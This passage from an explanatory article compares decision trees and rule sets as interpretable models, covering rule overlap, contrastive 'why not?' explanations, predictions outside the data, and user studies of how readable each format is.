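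Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested how short rules affect overlap. Their method rewards brevity and penalises overlap. Without the reward for brevity, the average rule length rose from 3.17 to 6.88 and their measure of overlap fell from 0.09 to 0.04, as one would expect if extra conditions keep rules from overlapping. Without the penalty for overlap, however, the overlap rose to 0.16 and the average length also rose, to 3.54, so on these data the method could avoid some of the overlap without making the rules longer.

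### "Why not?" questions

People often want to know why a case did not get a different prediction, or what would have to change for it to get one. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* calls the answer a contrastive explanation. Suppose the tree predicts class c for a point v. A set of features Y is a contrastive explanation if

there is a point x in the feature space with xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and the tree's prediction for x is not c,

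and no smaller part of Y has this property. In other words, changing the features in Y can change the prediction, and all of them have to change. The reading tree, for example, predicts "reads" for a short follow-up post by a known author. Making the post long would change the prediction, and so would making the author unknown. Length and author are therefore two separate contrastive explanations.

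These explanations are easy to find in a tree. For each path that leads to a different prediction, we list the features on which the case violates the path's conditions, then delete every list that contains a shorter list. Each path gives at most one explanation, and the running time grows only with the number of features times the number of such paths.

In the tic-tac-toe tree, suppose X holds the bottom right corner but not the centre or any other corner, so the tree doesn't predict a win. Five paths lead to a predicted win:

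| What the path requires | Squares that X would have to gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | centre | keep |
| Top left, bottom left | top left, bottom left | delete |
| Top left, top right | top left, top right | delete |
| Bottom right, bottom left | bottom left | keep |
| Bottom right, top right | top right | keep |

(The table leaves out the conditions that this board already meets by not holding a square.)

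So X needs only one more square, which can be the centre, the bottom left corner or the top right corner. These lists also give the explanation of the original prediction, which has to include at least one feature from each list. Here, the explanation is that X holds none of those three squares. The same relationship holds for any classifier. The smallest contrastive explanation is just the shortest list, but the smallest explanation of a prediction can be hard to find.

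A member-only description is much less useful for working out what would move a customer to another group. According to the first tree, the supermarket customer who visits 12 times a month and spends $10 per visit would join the weekly group by spending $50 or more per visit. The member-only description of the daily group, "at least 8 visits", shows only that the customer would leave the group by coming less often. At 5 visits and $10 per visit, the customer would fit none of the three descriptions. Even with all three descriptions, it is unclear whether spending more would change the customer's group, because a customer with 12 visits at $60 fits both "weekly" and "daily".

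The same procedure can produce contrastive explanations from any set of rules that covers the whole feature space and never gives one point two different predictions, even if the rules don't form a partition. Rules for the same group may overlap, as the shortened rules for the supermarket's regulars do. But the set must still describe all the other groups.

### Answers where there are no data

A contrastive explanation is only as reliable as the prediction for the changed case. No customer in the supermarket's data makes 12 visits and spends $60 each time, so the tree's prediction of "weekly" is a guess. Such guesses can be arbitrary. The two trees for the friend's dates are the same size and fit all four past cases, but they make opposite predictions for both difficult weekends. A rule set that leaves the cold weekend unclassified describes the evidence more accurately than either tree.

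But the gaps in a short rule set don't reliably match the gaps in the data. "At least 8 visits" also covers a customer who spends $500 on each of 100 visits, though no customer in the table is remotely similar. Short descriptions set no limit in most directions, so they extend into empty regions as a tree's leaves do. Bounding boxes would show much better where the data end, but they can require two conditions for every feature.

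A tree can also leave some cases unanswered. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares two kinds of model that pass difficult cases to a more complex, opaque one. A rule list passes on every case that no rule covers, and a tree passes on the cases in its weak leaves. Across 13 datasets with ten random splits each, there was no evidence of a difference in accuracy when both models answered the same share of cases. On the three largest datasets, the differences were at most 0.4 points.

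So a tree can cover the whole space without making a prediction everywhere. But a leaf can perform well on its own data and still extend far beyond them. In the tree that tests day and then TV, the leaf for weekends with bad TV contains two cases, both "yes" and both in warm weather. The leaf also covers cold weekends with bad TV, and its record gives no reason to withhold a prediction for them.

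### Whether shorter descriptions help readers

The user study closest to the supermarket example favours trees. Witschel, Loo and Riesen, in *How to Support Customer Segmentation with Useful Cluster Descriptions*, clustered 8,000 people from a fundraising dataset into 15 groups and asked 46 students about two of them. Fifteen students saw each cluster's averages and most common values, 15 saw a tree, and 16 saw rules.

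When asked for the typical age in one cluster, 14 of the 15 students who saw the averages relied on the mean of 53, although people in their fifties were not the largest age group. Two of the rules mentioned people who did not respond to health publications, and eight of the 16 students who saw the rules wrongly concluded from this that the whole cluster wasn't health-conscious. The cluster's members responded to health publications at a rate of 47 percent, compared with 20 percent in the full dataset. When the students later saw all three formats, the tree was the most popular and the rules were unpopular in every group. Students who chose the tree usually cited its simplicity.

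The tree succeeded partly because it left out age and health publications, so students couldn't get a wrong answer about them from it, although some guessed the age anyway. Each tree separated one cluster from everyone else, so the study didn't test whether a single tree for all 15 clusters would be readable.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared formats by asking people to classify cases. According to *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), the study measured the accuracy, speed and confidence of 51 non-expert participants. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats. A complete decision table has exactly one entry for every combination of answers, so it is also a partition. A format can evidently cover the whole feature space and still be easy to use, at least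 for classifying cases.

A larger model isn't always harder to use. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), people familiar with programming answered questions about a 31-node tree and a much shorter ordered rule list. They were at least as accurate with the tree, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02, 46 samples). But the tree was shown as a diagram and the list as program code, so the layout may have mattered as much as the structure.

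Lakkaraju and colleagues report the strongest result in favour of independent rules. They gave 47 students from a data-mining course either the unordered rules their method produced or an ordered list, both learned from the medical data. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions and wrote descriptions of the patients with two diseases.

| Measure | Unordered rules | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
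| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students with the ordered list often forgot that a rule excludes everyone who fits an earlier one, which is good evidence that hidden negations confuse readers. The size of the difference is less certain. If the two groups were about equal in size, only around eight descriptions of the ordered list were correct, and the times and word counts for that list depend on those few. The marking guidelines also required the structure of the rules but did not mention the default or the tie-breaking rule, so students with the unordered set may not have had to describe its hidden parts. The study included no trees, which show the negations on the path.

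Other studies varied length more directly, but only among rules or formulas. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey, sent to 70 undergraduates, in which people applied the paper's compact rules in less than half the time they needed for rules from two older methods, CBA and Ripper. The compact rules also differed in form, because one condition could list several values.

Besides speed and understanding, a reader may want a description that is convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that a good model should convince its users, and that researchers rarely look beyond simplicity. Their experiments with learned rules collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people in four subject areas. Adding a condition makes a rule longer, but it might also make the rule more convincing, even if the condition isn't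 needed to identify the group.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a study of financial decisions, showed participants a formula for predicting loan outcomes or fraud and three simplified rules based on it. For all four versions, 92 to 100 percent of answers about a feature's effect were correct. Participants found the simplified rules easier but disagreed about which was most useful. Finance and risk professionals chose a rule based on the direction of each effect in 57 percent of assessments, while AI researchers chose versions based on points in 72 percent. Nobody saw how accurate the versions were, so the choices don't show how much accuracy people would give up for simplicity.

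None of these studies isolates the effect of the conditions that a path contains only because the tree has to cover the whole space. The formats they compared differed in layout, number of rules or information, and often in several at once. A direct test could take one tree, delete the conditions that exclude only empty regions, and show the two versions to different readers in the same layout. Readers would need to describe the known groups, classify unusual new cases and answer "why not?" questions, because the shorter version could make the first task easier and the other two harder.
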